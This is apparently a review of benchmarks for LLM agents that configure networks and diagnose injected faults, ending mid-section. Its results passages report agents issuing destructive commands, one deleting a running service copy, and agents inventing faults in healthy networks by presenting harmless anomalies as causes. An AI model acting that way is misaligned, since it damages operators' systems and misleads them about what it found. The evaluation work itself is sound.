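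When the agent issues a configuration command, the second machine enters a pending state while the routers converge, then moves to a stable or error state without further input. Twabi and colleagues impose "bounded convergence", so a network that hasn't settled within a fixed time counts as an error. An agent also has at most 100 turns and 30 minutes, so every run ends.

The score has three parts. Completeness is the share of required properties that the final network satisfies. Robustness is 1 if the network satisfies all of them and still does after the software repeats the agent's whole sequence of configuration commands, and 0 otherwise. Validity is the share of the agent's commands that the platform recognises. With equal weights,

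Score = (completeness + robustness + validity) / 3

Suppose an agent meets 3 of 4 properties and 18 of its 20 commands are valid. Completeness is 0.75 and validity is 0.90. Robustness is 0 because incomplete solutions get no credit for it. The score is (0.75 + 0 + 0.90)/3 = 0.55.

The success rate and the separate parts of the score are more useful than this average, which is easy to misread. An agent that issued one valid command to read the network's state and then stopped would score 0.33, even if the network met none of the requirements. Three of the four models that Twabi and colleagues tested averaged less than that.

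### A configuration that works once

Robustness matters because automation software often applies the same configuration again, for instance to undo unauthorised changes. A configuration is idempotent if applying it a second time doesn't change the network. In an example from Twabi and colleagues, an agent connects two routers with OSPF. Its commands start the protocol, include the link's addresses, make every port passive and then make port eth0 active again. A passive port doesn't send the regular "hello" messages that OSPF routers use to detect each other.

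This works on a new router, but on a running router, where eth0 is already in use, the third command briefly stops its hello messages until the fourth restarts them. If the neighbour misses enough of these messages, it drops the connection and the routers have to re-establish it. The configuration text is the same in both cases, so comparing it with a correct answer wouldn't reveal the problem.

Twabi and colleagues' example of a configuration that passes a static test but fails their robustness test could well pass both under their formula, because they check the properties after the network has settled. If the connection drops for a few seconds while the commands run again and then recovers, robustness is still 1. To detect the interruption, they would have to send traffic continuously during the rerun.

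### Results by difficulty

Twabi and colleagues group NetAgentBench's five tasks into levels named after Cisco's professional certificates. In the basic task, the agent sets up RIP on four routers. At the intermediate level, it sets up OSPF on five routers in one task and repairs a failed OSPF connection in another. Both expert tasks use BGP. In one, the agent connects a company to two internet providers, and in the other it repairs faulty route filters.

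| Model | Mean score | Success rate | Runs with a "meltdown" | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.508 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 0.310 | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.231 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.221 | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60 per cent of runs on the basic task, 13.3 per cent at the intermediate level and 16.7 per cent at the expert level. No other model exceeded 3.3 per cent at the intermediate or expert level. Twabi and colleagues attribute the low success rates at the intermediate level to OSPF, in which addresses, areas and connections depend on each other in sequence, so an early mistake spoils the later steps.

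The number of runs is unclear. Twabi and colleagues say each model attempted each of the five tasks 25 times, which would make 125 runs per model, but they report 75. The percentages fit 15 attempts at each task, since 9 successes out of 15, 4 out of 30 and 5 out of 30 make 18 out of 75, or 24 per cent. If there were 15 attempts, GPT-5's intermediate and expert results differ by a single run. The fall in success after the basic task is clear, but GPT-5's success rate gives little support to the claim that OSPF is harder than BGP.

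### Meltdown and collapse

Twabi and colleagues use "exploration meltdown" for a run in which the agent responds to failure in an increasingly unhelpful way. Their software reports one if any of five things happens:

- the agent repeats the same command at least four times in a row;
- at least three of any five successive commands are destructive;
- the score is still below 0.1 after more than 25 turns;
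- the agent takes ten diagnostic steps in a row;
- the agent submits with a score below 0.30.

GPT-5 had the most meltdowns, mainly because it issued clusters of destructive commands on the harder tasks. Twabi and colleagues attribute this to its longer and more ambitious attempts. But Qwen3-Coder-30b took slightly more turns on average and had fewer meltdowns, so length alone can't explain the difference. Length better explains Llama-3.3's results, since that model usually stopped before it could get into a loop.

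"Coherence collapse" means that an agent destroys parts of a configuration that were already correct. Twabi and colleagues track it by adding up constructive commands over a run and subtracting a penalty for destructive ones. On the OSPF tasks, all four models satisfied about a quarter of the required properties and then began to lose coherence. Qwen3-Coder-30b issued about 1.7 diagnostic commands for every constructive one and made little progress before its coherence declined.

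These measures count types of command, but the same command can be a mistake in one run and a repair in another. In the NetConfArena example, the agent had to delete an offset list to restore the right route, and a count of destructive commands could include this deletion as a sign of lost coherence. A ratio of 1.7 is not necessarily excessive either. If diagnostic commands make up 59 per cent of an agent's actions, as they did for one of the DeepSeek settings, the agent issues at least 1.4 diagnostic commands for every change. It is more important whether the agent uses what it finds, and judging that requires reading the trajectory.

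### Is the benchmark deterministic?

Twabi and colleagues offer a proof that their benchmark is deterministic, meaning that the same commands on the same task always produce the same score. In their proof, building a task's network always gives the same starting state, each command leads to exactly one next state, and reading the final state gives one set of answers. They conclude that all variation in the scores comes from the agents.

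The proof is valid for the state machines, but it assumes that an emulated network behaves like one. Some combinations of BGP policies have two stable outcomes, and the order in which routes arrive determines which one the network reaches. Convergence also has a time limit, so a network that settles just in time on an idle computer may take too long on a busy one, and the same commands then end in an error.

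The proof also assumes perfect observability, meaning that read commands always give complete and accurate information about every required property. Twabi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation. In practice, software must extract this information from text whose format varies between router versions, and long tables can be cut short. Twabi and colleagues also accept that a short time limit can make a sound configuration count as a failure.

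Some of the variation that Twabi and colleagues attribute to the agents could come from the emulator. Replaying one fixed list of commands many times and comparing the scores would test this directly, but they report no such test. The scores might well agree almost every time on networks of four or five routers, but this would need to be measured.

### The dispute over realism

The benchmarks' designers criticise each other's work as unrealistic. Liu and colleagues object that NetArena's networks have a single router with a few simple subnetworks, and that its agents use Linux commands instead of a manufacturer's. The criticism is fair for NetArena's routing tasks, because an agent that repairs one router never has to make several routers agree. But NetConfArena's networks are small and don't mix equipment from different manufacturers, and its scores don't account for delay or congestion.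 NetAgentBench also uses several routers, but they run FRRouting, an open-source program, instead of a manufacturer's software.

Twabi and colleagues in turn criticise NetConfBench, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. They describe it as a test of single-shot answers. This is wrong even for the version they cite, *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which agents read the network, apply commands and respond to feedback over several turns. Agents also do this in the July 2026 revision, which has the same title (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Twabi and colleagues also object to scoring against a reference answer. That objection was stronger in 2025, when each task had only one reference solution and two of the three scores measured similarity to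 it.

The proposal is a working document, not a standard. Three of its four authors also wrote the NetConfArena paper, so the two projects are not independent.

### A shared format for tasks

Researchers describe tasks in incompatible ways, which makes it hard to run one group's agent on another group's problems. Cui and colleagues propose a common file format with five main parts: the request in ordinary language, the topology, the starting configuration of each device, one or more valid solutions, and the tests. Each solution includes its commands, the reasoning behind them, and its source. The initial collection has 40 tasks.

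The tests now determine whether a run is correct. The software uses similarity to the stored solutions only to diagnose failures, and it compares each run with the closest one, so an agent isn't penalised for choosing a less common method. The format also accepts results from scripts and other conventional software. Liu and colleagues left such software out of their comparison because it needs a formal specification instead of a request in ordinary language.

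If an agent passes every test with commands that differ substantially from the stored solutions, the framework adds its commands to them. This gradually reduces the bias towards the first expert's answer. But this method relies on thorough tests, because a configuration with an undetected fault would also be added.

The proposal's example shows how difficult it is to write neutral tests. Two routers, NewYork and Washington, share two links, and NewYork needs a main route and a backup. The expert's solution gives the address of the next router, 192.0.2.2. A second solution, supposedly collected from a successful run, specifies the outgoing port instead. The printed test requires the next address to be 192.0.2.2, but a router normally lists a route of the second kind as directly connected, with no next address. The second solution would therefore probably fail the test, even though solutions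 are supposed to pass it before being added to the list.

A shared format doesn't settle how agents should operate the emulator. Du's (2026) presentation of the proposal, *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents*, compares the emulator's basic programming interface with a set of higher-level actions and reusable procedures. Across four tasks, the higher-level set reduced the average time by 47 per cent and the amount of text the model processed by 81 per cent. Two groups using the same tasks and model could therefore get very different results unless they also agree on the interface.

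## Fault-finding experiments in emulated networks

An agent looking for a network fault first has to work out what is wrong, whereas an agent configuring a network is told what the result should be. Researchers test fault-finding by fault injection. They break an emulated network in a way they have chosen, so they know the right diagnosis in advance. Recent agents usually notice that such a network is broken, but they are less reliable at finding where the fault is and what caused it. They also sometimes report faults in networks that have none.

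### From injection to score

The platform that Wang and colleagues present in their *Network Arena* paper is called NIKA. Each incident in it has three parts: a network scenario, an issue and a traffic load. The scenario sets the devices, links, starting configuration and available measurements. The issue is the fault itself, which NIKA stores as

I = (device, component, root cause)

For example, (switch1, eth0, link down) means that the link at port eth0 of switch1 has failed. The traffic load is part of the incident because some faults, such as an undersized queue, only show when the network is busy.

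Wang and colleagues made 640 incidents by combining 54 issues with five kinds of network, four of which come in small, medium and large versions. The issues include cut links, crashed routers, wrong settings, overloaded devices and attacks. NIKA injects them using Linux's traffic-control functions for faults on links, a program that overloads a device's processor or memory, and scripts that stop processes or change configurations. The agent has more than 30 tools for testing reachability, reading port counters and routing tables, and fetching logs.

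One of the issues is incast, in which many computers send to the same receiver at once and overflow the queue in front of it. The experimenter chooses a data-centre network and a target, port eth0 on switch s1. NIKA starts the network with moderate traffic spread evenly between the computers, then makes them all send to the target at the same time. The queue fills and packets are lost, so the senders resend them.

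The agent starts work only after this. In Wang and colleagues' example, it may use every tool, but only on one group of switches. NIKA logs each tool call with its result and stores the network's true measurements at that moment, so a researcher can later check what the agent could have seen. The agent writes a report, and a second step extracts its answers and submits them for scoring. The correct answers for this incident are that there is a fault, that it is at eth0 on s1, and that its cause is incast. An agent that reported "congestion somewhere near s1" would have detected the fault without fully locating or explaining it.

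### Detecting, locating and explaining a fault

Wang and colleagues tested three models twice on each of 150 incidents, choosing the faulty devices and components at random for each run. The agents received no complaint from a user, so they had to find the symptoms themselves.

| Model | Detected | Located | Explained | Tool calls | Time per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.7 | 176 s |
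| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 15.0 | 243 s |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 28.4 | 359 s |

Every incident in this test contained a fault, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent on detection. The test therefore measures how often an agent misses a fault, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

Locating a fault is harder than detecting one because a single fault can cause symptoms in many places. If a router in the middle of a network stops forwarding, computers on both sides lose contact, and any of them can appear to be at fault. Wang and colleagues compared results on networks with an average of 11, 27 and 101 devices. Detection scores stayed about the same as the networks grew, but scores for locating faults and identifying their causes fell.

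To explain a fault, the agent must also connect the symptoms to a mechanism. GPT-5 located 97 per cent of link failures but only 58 per cent of resource-contention faults, in which a device or link has more work than it can handle. In the trajectories for faults with less direct symptoms, Wang and colleagues found that the agent tended to give vague diagnoses such as "link unstable" or "transient congestion", even when the measurements showed corrupted frames or packets dropped from a queue.

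Fewer than 2 per cent of either GPT model's tool calls produced an error, so malformed commands don't explain the failures. The choice of tools seems to matter more. GPT-5 used application tests, such as fetching a web page, more widely, and many of the injected faults slow an application without cutting its connection. But GPT-5-mini used these tests more often in its failed runs than in its successful ones, so having the right measurement was not enough for a run to succeed.

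### Giving the agent a procedure

An agent can do much better on NIKA with the same model if it follows a fixed procedure. *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that follows a troubleshooting method taught by the equipment maker Cisco. The agent first tests whether all computers can reach each other. If this reveals nothing, it inspects the network in a set order, starting with links and addresses, then routing, individual computers and finally their services. It matches the symptoms to a family of faults and opens a written guide to that family, which lists the likely causes and a test for each.

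Suppose a router has lost contact with an OSPF neighbour. The port could be down, or it could be working while the routing software is at fault. SADE checks the port before it chooses a guide, which keeps the agent from committing to the first explanation that fits.

The researchers score the diagnoses with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the named causes that are right, with recall R, the share of the real causes that the agent names:

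F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that names two causes when only one is real has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On 523 NIKA incidents, SADE scored 0.77 for root causes. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 0.55 with the same model as SADE. A simple agent using the ReAct method scored 0.40 with GPT-5.

Tseng and colleagues attribute the 22-point gap between SADE and Claude Code to "the diagnostic policy alone". That policy includes 15 written guides and a set of scripts that inspect many devices at once, so the order of the steps may account for only part of the gain. They developed SADE on one NIKA scenario that covers 36 of the 54 issues, and tested it on the other scenarios. The test networks were therefore new to SADE, but most of the fault types probably weren't. The result is good evidence that the procedure transfers to other networks, but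 weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar faults.

### When the ticket is wrong

Operators often learn of a fault from a ticket, a written complaint that may be vague or mistaken. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, tests how agents handle these tickets. It has 200 scenarios on eight networks of 4 to 32 devices, which run on Kathará, the emulator that NIKA also uses. In 80 scenarios, the ticket accurately describes a real fault. In 24 it blames a healthy device for a real fault, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the ticket reports a fault in a healthy network.

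The agents have 22 tools and 20 turns. They receive the ticket and an overview of the devices and their connections, but not the configuration files. For scenarios with a fault, the experimenters' software injects it and checks that it took effect before the agent starts.

In one scenario, the software changes the network mask of a computer called pc1. The mask determines which addresses a computer can reach directly. The new mask covers only four addresses and leaves out pc1's gateway, the router that connects it to the rest of the network. The agent built on Claude Code read pc1's address and routes, saw a test packet to the gateway fail and named the mask as the cause. It proposed restoring the original mask and adding the missing default route.

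An LLM, GPT-5 mini, judges each diagnosis against the known answer. The main score weights the correct diagnosis at 0.7 and the explanation at 0.3. The agent got the full 1.0 for pc1. The judge rates the proposed repair and the reasoning separately. Tseng and colleagues ran SADE, Claude Code and the ReAct agent three times on every scenario, with the same models as in the SADE experiment. The table gives the average main score for runs in which the agent submitted an answer.

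| Scenario | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, accurate ticket | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 |
| Real fault, wrong device blamed | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 |
| Real fault, wrong cause given | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 |
| No fault | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 |

Misleading tickets did little harm when the fault was real. A stopped program or a missing route leaves evidence, and the agents dropped the ticket's claim once they found that evidence. But an agent can reach the same answer by ignoring the ticket's mistake or by deliberately checking the claim, so these scenarios don't show which it did.

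On healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 24 per cent of the runs it answered, ReAct in 16 per cent and Claude Code in 11 per cent. In the trajectories, the agents usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless and presented it as the cause. SADE's guides, which helped it most on NIKA, gave it more such things to find. This result is unfavourable to the researchers' own agent, so it is unlikely to reflect a bias towards it.

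These percentages exclude runs in which the agent ran out of turns before answering, which happened most often with Claude Code. Counting those runs as failures removes Claude Code's apparent advantage over ReAct. Both then correctly cleared the network in about 82 per cent of runs, and SADE did so in about 74 per cent.

### How the wording changes the answer

To see whether the wording of a false ticket matters, Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 tickets in five ways and left the network unchanged. A "naive" reporter uses everyday language and confidently names a cause, while a "novice" apologizes and names none. The other three versions change the tone of these tickets or remove identifiers, such as addresses and device names.

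| Ticket | Identifiers per ticket | False faults: SADE | False faults: Claude Code | False faults: ReAct | No answer, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, technical | 3.2 | 24% | 11% | 16% | 5% |
| Naive | 2.1 | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Novice | 1.9 | 32% | 20% | 39% | 11% |
| Novice, but confident | 1.9 | 27% | 19% | 37% | 13% |
| Naive, but unsure | 2.1 | 28% | 51% | 32% | 19% |
| Naive, unsure, no identifiers | 0 | 34% | 74% | 45% | 22% |

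Hesitant reporters misled agents more than confident ones did, although language models' tendency to defer to users might suggest the reverse. When a ticket firmly blames a certain port, the agent can inspect the port and reject the claim, but no single measurement can refute a ticket that says only that "something" near the gateway must be going wrong.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the agent. When the naive reporter became unsure, Claude Code's main score fell from 0.911 to 0.486, while SADE's fell from 0.773 to 0.698. On tickets with no identifiers, Claude Code gave no answer in 49 per cent of runs, and 74 per cent of the answers it did give were wrong. It therefore correctly identified a healthy network in about 13 per cent of these runs, compared with about 61 per cent for SADE.

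Some of the false tickets are also unfair to the agents. In one, users complain that their gateway "drops out for a few seconds at random". The experimenters know that nothing is wrong because they injected no fault, but the agent has only a few minutes to look. A test with no lost packets shows that the gateway works now, but is little evidence of whether it failed earlier. A sensible engineer might report no current fault and keep monitoring, but the agents have to decide whether an anomaly exists. Separate results for intermittent and permanent complaints would show how much this matters.

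Claude Code also made more tool calls when complaints were vague, with 30 per answered run on tickets without identifiers, compared with 13 on tickets that accurately reported a real fault. Across the experiments, runs without an answer made up 9 per cent of all runs but 23 per cent of the cost.

### When the agent carries out the repair

In FaulT-Bench, the agents proposed repairs that nobody carried out, and the judge gave these proposals average scores between 0.90 and 0.95. In NetArena, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the agent applies its changes to the network, so it can also make the damage worse.

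NetArena has three applications. In data-centre planning, the agent writes a program that analyses or changes a map of 5,493 components, which involves no fault-finding. In the routing application, the agent repairs a small network with a single router. The third application is an online shop of 11 services that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. Rules determine which service may contact which.

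The software can inject five kinds of routing fault, from a disabled port to blocked traffic, and has three or four ways to inject each. For the shop, it edits the access rules. It might change the permitted port from 9555 to 8080, so a service that still contacts another at the old port gets no reply. It can also add a rule that lets in a service that should have no access. That fault doesn't break any connections, so an agent that looks only for broken ones would miss it. For harder tasks, the software injects two faults together.

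Zhou and colleagues tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an earlier generation of models from 2024. Average correctness across the three applications was 24 per cent, and the best agent stayed below 60 per cent. The paper's summary table gives the average as 44 per cent, with no explanation for the difference, so the average is only a rough guide. Researchers can submit newer agents for the same applications through Froot-NetSys' *NetArena Agentbeats Leaderboard*.

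How these agents failed is more useful to know than their average performance. Some reached a correct answer but violated a constraint, while others respected the constraints but left the fault in place even though a safe repair existed. In the shop, GPT-4o agents tended to act too aggressively, for example by removing an access rule and changing a protocol together. One agent deleted a running copy of a service, which immediately interrupted the service. In the routing application, an agent assigned wrong addresses and broke connections that had worked.

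On 150 tasks in the shop, GPT-4o with the ReAct method and Qwen2.5 with worked examples looked about equally correct and equally safe. On 2,000 tasks, the GPT-4o agent scored noticeably lower on safety. The lower score doesn't prove that it did more damage, because NetArena also counts a failed fix as unsafe.

### Newer models on recorded cases

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. The researchers, most of them at the equipment maker Huawei, turned maintenance cases from real telecom networks into 126 fault-finding tasks. They recorded how devices from several manufacturers responded to commands, and their software replays these responses to the agent instead of running a network. In some tasks, the command that would reveal the fault directly is unavailable, so the agent has to infer the fault from other measurements.

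The agent has to name the device, the affected object (such as a port or a route) and the cause. Yan and colleagues count an answer as fully correct only if it matches the experts' answer. They also score locations and causes separately by overlap:

Overlap = number of items in both answers / number of items in either answer

If the agent names two locations and only one of them is faulty, the overlap is 1/2. The evidence score is the share of the experts' diagnostic commands that the agent also ran.

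| Agent and model | Fully correct | Location overlap | Cause overlap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 64.0% | 74.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 55.4% | 70.9% | 26.8% |
| HermesAgent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 45.0% | 59.5% | 35.0% |
| HermesAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 37.7% | 49.5% | 41.1% |

All four agents did better on causes than on locations, whereas agents on NIKA did better on locations. This is probably because an agent can often infer the kind of fault from its symptoms without knowing which port or route is responsible. Whether the cause or the location is harder to identify depends on how precisely the agent must specify the location in each experiment.

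Yan and colleagues conclude from the evidence scores that agents often give correct answers without collecting the evidence an operator would need. This is a reasonable concern, but the score counts only the exact commands on the experts' route. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 was fully correct twice as often as HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet ran a smaller share of those commands. The score may therefore reflect how closely an agent follows the experts' method more than how well it supports its diagnosis. The comparison between models is also uncertain because the agent software changes along with the model.

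When a network does have a fault, the difficulty has partly moved from detecting it to finding its cause and repairing it. GPT-5 detected most of NIKA's faults, while GPT-5.5 still failed to fully diagnose more than half of CTBench's. But FaulT-Bench shows that agents have trouble recognising a healthy network, which is also part of detection. It also shows that causes can be easy to find when an accurate ticket describes a fault in a small network. The ReAct agent with GPT-5 scored 0.94 there and 0.40 on NIKA, where it had no ticket. The two scores measure different things on different networks and faults, but a gap that wide suggests that the starting information matters a great deal.

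The evidence is least certain on whether agents can repair faults. CTBench can't test this because it uses recordings, which don't change when an agent issues a command. Its other 108 tasks, called "path restoration", ask the agent to work out the route that traffic takes, not to restore a broken one. In NetAgentBench, agents do execute their changes, but GPT-5 rarely succeeded at the two levels that include repair tasks.

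### How the designs differ

| Benchmark | Network | Starting information | Agent's task | Includes healthy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIKA | Emulated | No report | Diagnose | No |
| FaulT-Bench | Emulated | Accurate or wrong ticket | Diagnose and propose a repair | Yes |
| NetArena, routing and shop | Emulated | Actual connection test results | Repair | No |
| CTBench, fault tasks | Recorded | Problem description | Diagnose | No |

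A newer platform, NetOpsBench (2026), is closest to NIKA. It injects faults into emulated data-centre networks and gives every agent the same topology, measurements and time window.

The designs also differ in whether the agent chooses from a known set of faults. NIKA and CTBench use standard labels for causes, so a program can score the answers exactly. But a developer who knows the list can write a guide for each entry, as SADE's developers did for families of faults. FaulT-Bench accepts a free-text description, which is closer to how an engineer would report a fault, but it relies on an LLM to judge whether the description is right. NetArena avoids this problem in its repair tasks by testing the network after the repair, although its faults still come from a fixed catalogue.

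A model can also learn a fixed catalogue. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on NetArena's planning tasks. A version trained on medium tasks got every medium task right but failed on the hard ones, and only the version trained on all three levels scored above 96 per cent at every level. A high score on generated tasks may therefore show only that the model was trained on tasks from the same generator.

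A written repair and an executed one can also give different results. To fix pc1 in the FaulT-Bench example, the agent has to restore both the mask and the default route. If it leaves out the route, a judge reading the repair might not notice. On a running network, pc1 would still be unable to reach other networks, and a simple test would show it.

### What injected faults leave out

An injected fault usually has one or two causes that somebody chose in advance. NIKA also doesn't weight its incidents by how often each fault happens on real networks. Of its 640 incidents, 68 involve a wrongly configured address on a computer and one involves a router that has run out of MPLS labels, largely because the first fault can occur in many more of the emulated networks. An agent that succeeds on 55 per cent of such incidents could do much better or much worse on the mix of faults in an operator's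 own network.

An emulated network that started minutes ago also has little history, and it has no old workarounds or forgotten dependencies unless the experimenters add them. An engineer would normally ask what changed before the trouble began, and Alibaba's production system BiAn can use records of past incidents. Zhou and colleagues list similar gaps: noisy or missing measurements, gradual changes in how a network is run, and a mixture of tools. They don't claim that success in an emulator shows an agent is ready for deployment.

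The agent's tools nearly always keep working during an experiment, but in a real outage engineers may lose their monitoring and remote access along with the network, as Tseng and colleagues point out in the SADE paper. A single incident can also produce hundreds of alerts, according to Wang and colleagues, and someone has to decide which to ignore. An agent that begins with a clean reachability test skips much of this work.

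Real cases solve some of these problems, but researchers still have to choose which ones to use. The FaulT-Bench team wrote its tickets by hand because real ones are hard to obtain. For CTBench, Yan and colleagues kept 126 of 205 candidate fault cases. They discarded a case if the experts couldn't agree that it was solvable and had a complete answer, so the benchmark leaves out incidents that experts find ambiguous.

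## Experiments on physical testbeds

Researchers have tried LLM agents on physical testbeds for mobile networks and optical links, and the agents can usually read the equipment's state and change its settings. It is much less clear whether they make better decisions than a simple program, because few of these experiments include a comparison that would show this.

### What real equipment adds

Timing is the most important thing that physical testbeds add. *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026), a comparison of the two methods on satellite networks, points out that many simulators stop the clock while an agent chooses its next action, so a slow model isn't penalized. On real equipment, traffic keeps arriving while the model runs. If a link receives 100 megabits per second more than it can carry and the model takes 3 seconds to answer, 300 megabits of excess traffic arrive before the agent acts.

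An emulator can run in real time, but its virtual devices may share one computer. *Taming the Agentic RAN*, which uses a mobile network with a simulated radio link, attributes one of its limitations to the computing power needed to run two software modems at once. Using separate physical devices removes the distortion caused by sharing a computer.

Real equipment also responds to load in ways that models simplify. *Virne* (2025), a simulated benchmark for allocating network resources, averages out microsecond queueing delays and small variations in delay. It leaves out the slowdowns that other programs on the same machine can cause.

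Radio conditions are even harder to imitate because signals fade, reflect and interfere with each other. Experimenters choose how many of these effects to include. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) connected a base station to two commercial 5G devices by cable on POWDER, a wireless testbed in the United States, and weakened the signal with a programmable attenuator. This setup makes conditions easy to repeat but excludes most outside interference.

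Products from different manufacturers can behave differently even when they follow the same standard. For this reason, *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a radio controller with two smartphones that have different chipsets.

### The FABRIC testbed

FABRIC is a large shared testbed for research on networks and distributed computing. It launched in 2019 and builds on GENI, an earlier testbed that closed in August 2023, according to *Sharing GPUs and Programmable Switches in a Federated Testbed with SHARY* (2025). Its equipment is in universities, national laboratories and commercial data centres. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, count 35 sites: 31 in the United States, three in Europe and one in Japan.

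A researcher using FABRIC writes a Python program that describes the computers and links an experiment needs. FABRIC then reserves an isolated share of its resources, called a slice. A slice can include virtual machines with graphics processors, links of 100 gigabits per second, and switches whose packet handling the researcher can reprogram. Another researcher can run the same program and get the same layout. FABRIC also connects to specialised wireless testbeds for radio experiments.

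Repeating an experiment with the same network layout may not produce the same numbers. Thareja and colleagues used an AI coding agent to help rerun earlier FABRIC experiments on congestion control, which is how a sender adjusts its speed to the network. In one set of 1,273 runs, the BBRv1 method again did best against the older CUBIC when buffers were small, but in several settings its advantage was larger than in the original data. They conclude that the exact ratios depend on the testbed's current conditions and how its computers are configured.

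### How large is the gap between emulation and hardware?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning controllers for radio networks, defines the "sim-to-real gap" by comparing two controllers on the physical network. One is the best controller for the simulated network and the other is the best for the physical one:

Gap = J(π_physical) − J(π_simulated)

Here J is a controller's performance on the physical network. If the controller tuned on hardware delivers 300 megabits per second and the one tuned in simulation delivers 270, the gap is 30 megabits per second. Researchers usually don't know the best possible controller for the hardware, so they use the best one available.

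A simpler measurement is to run one controller on both the emulated and the physical network and subtract the scores. The difference includes any drop in score that every controller would have because the physical network is harder.

Few measurements of either kind exist for LLM network agents, and one of the clearest examples comes from research on vehicles instead. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) reports 27 runs of the same learned driving policy in each of three settings. The vehicles collided with each other 0.37 times per 100 metres in simulation, 2.10 times in a digital twin and 4.49 times in the physical lab. The fairest comparison is between the twin and the lab, because both used an extra program to follow the planned path, while the simulation applied the policy's actions directly.

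The collision rate more than doubled from the twin to the lab, but the runs varied so much that the size of the increase is uncertain. The standard deviation was 2.80 in the twin and 6.26 in the lab, and an average that leaves out the most extreme runs rose only from 1.47 to 2.45. The benchmark paper attributes the gap to sensor noise and to delays in communication and control. Similar delays affect network agents, but these figures don't apply to networks.

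*6GAgentGym* (2026) tests LLM network agents, but only in software. The agents first worked with a fast, approximate model of a network. The experimenters then replayed the agents' tool calls on 120 tasks in NS-3, a more detailed simulator. Success rates fell by 0 to 3.3 percentage points, with a mean of 2.2. The drop was about 4 points on the hardest tasks, where an agent had to restore degraded service and the timing of queues and handovers mattered.

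This result is encouraging for using the fast model, but a replay fixes the agent's actions in advance. If the detailed simulator had returned a different reading early in a run, the agent might have chosen a different next step.

The POWDER experiment comes closer to the required comparison. Researchers used LLMs to design controllers, tuned the controllers in a simulator calibrated to the testbed and then ran them on the hardware. Each controller ran only once under each radio condition, for about 120 seconds, so the results can't distinguish a gap between simulator and hardware from ordinary variation between runs. The LLMs designed the controllers beforehand, so the experiment tested those controllers rather than an agent making decisions during the run.

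### An LLM that chooses rate limits

In *Agentic Orchestration for SLA-Constrained Network Slicing in Programmable Mobile Data Planes* (2026), Moreira and colleagues use an LLM for one narrow decision on the FABRIC testbed. A mobile network's gateway carries subscribers' data between the radio network and the internet, and it can limit the data rate of each network slice. When a slice sends too much, the LLM helps decide how to change those limits.

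One FABRIC site runs the gateway software. Another runs a traffic generator in place of phones and base stations, but the packets cross real links. The five slices have limits that add up to 800 megabits per second: 200 for each of the two Gold slices, 150 for each of the two Silver slices and 100 for the Bronze slice.

Each run has four phases. Demand is normal in phase A, Bronze is overloaded in phase B, Silver is overloaded in phase C, and the network recovers in phase D. After every 10-second window of traffic, the LLM-based controller goes through the same steps:

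1. Software reads the gateway's counters and calculates how much traffic arrived, got through or exceeded its limit.
2. A program prepares a list of permitted sets of limits. Gold always keeps its initial limits.
3. The LLM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives the current phase, the measurements and the list, and names one option.
4. A validator checks that the option is on the list and obeys the rules. If the check fails, the current limits stay in place, which Moreira and colleagues call a fallback.
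5. If the chosen limits differ from the current ones, the software sends them to the gateway.

Moreira and colleagues compared five controllers, running each one ten times. E4 and E4b use the LLM. The last two columns give the average total throughput in megabits per second.

| Controller | Limits during overload | Phase B | Phase C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Stay at their initial values | 562.14 | 650.21 |
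| Threshold | Bronze falls to 50 in B, and each Silver slice to 120 in C | 507.73 | 574.58 |
| Greedy | The overloaded class gets more and Gold gets less | 562.14 | 650.22 |
| E4 | The LLM may lower or raise the overloaded class | 531.47 | 585.69 |
| E4b | The LLM may only keep or lower the overloaded class | 534.41 | 578.69 |

The network delivered less traffic under either LLM controller than when the limits were left alone. This could be reasonable if it protected Gold customers, but Moreira and colleagues measured only total traffic, so it is unknown whether Gold received better service. Gold's limits stayed the same in all 480 windows of E4 and E4b, as the rules required, but a limit only caps how much a slice may send, and its packets can still arrive late or get lost.

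It is also unclear how much protection Gold needed. In phase C, the gateway delivered about 650 megabits per second under Static, 65 to 72 more than under the LLM controllers, so the LLM controllers left some capacity unused.

The almost identical results for Static and Greedy are also odd. In phase B, Greedy raised Bronze's limit from 100 to 160 and lowered the others, yet the average total was the same to two decimal places. Either these changes barely affected the traffic or something other than the limits determined the total. Measurements for each class would help show which.

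### How valid choices can oscillate

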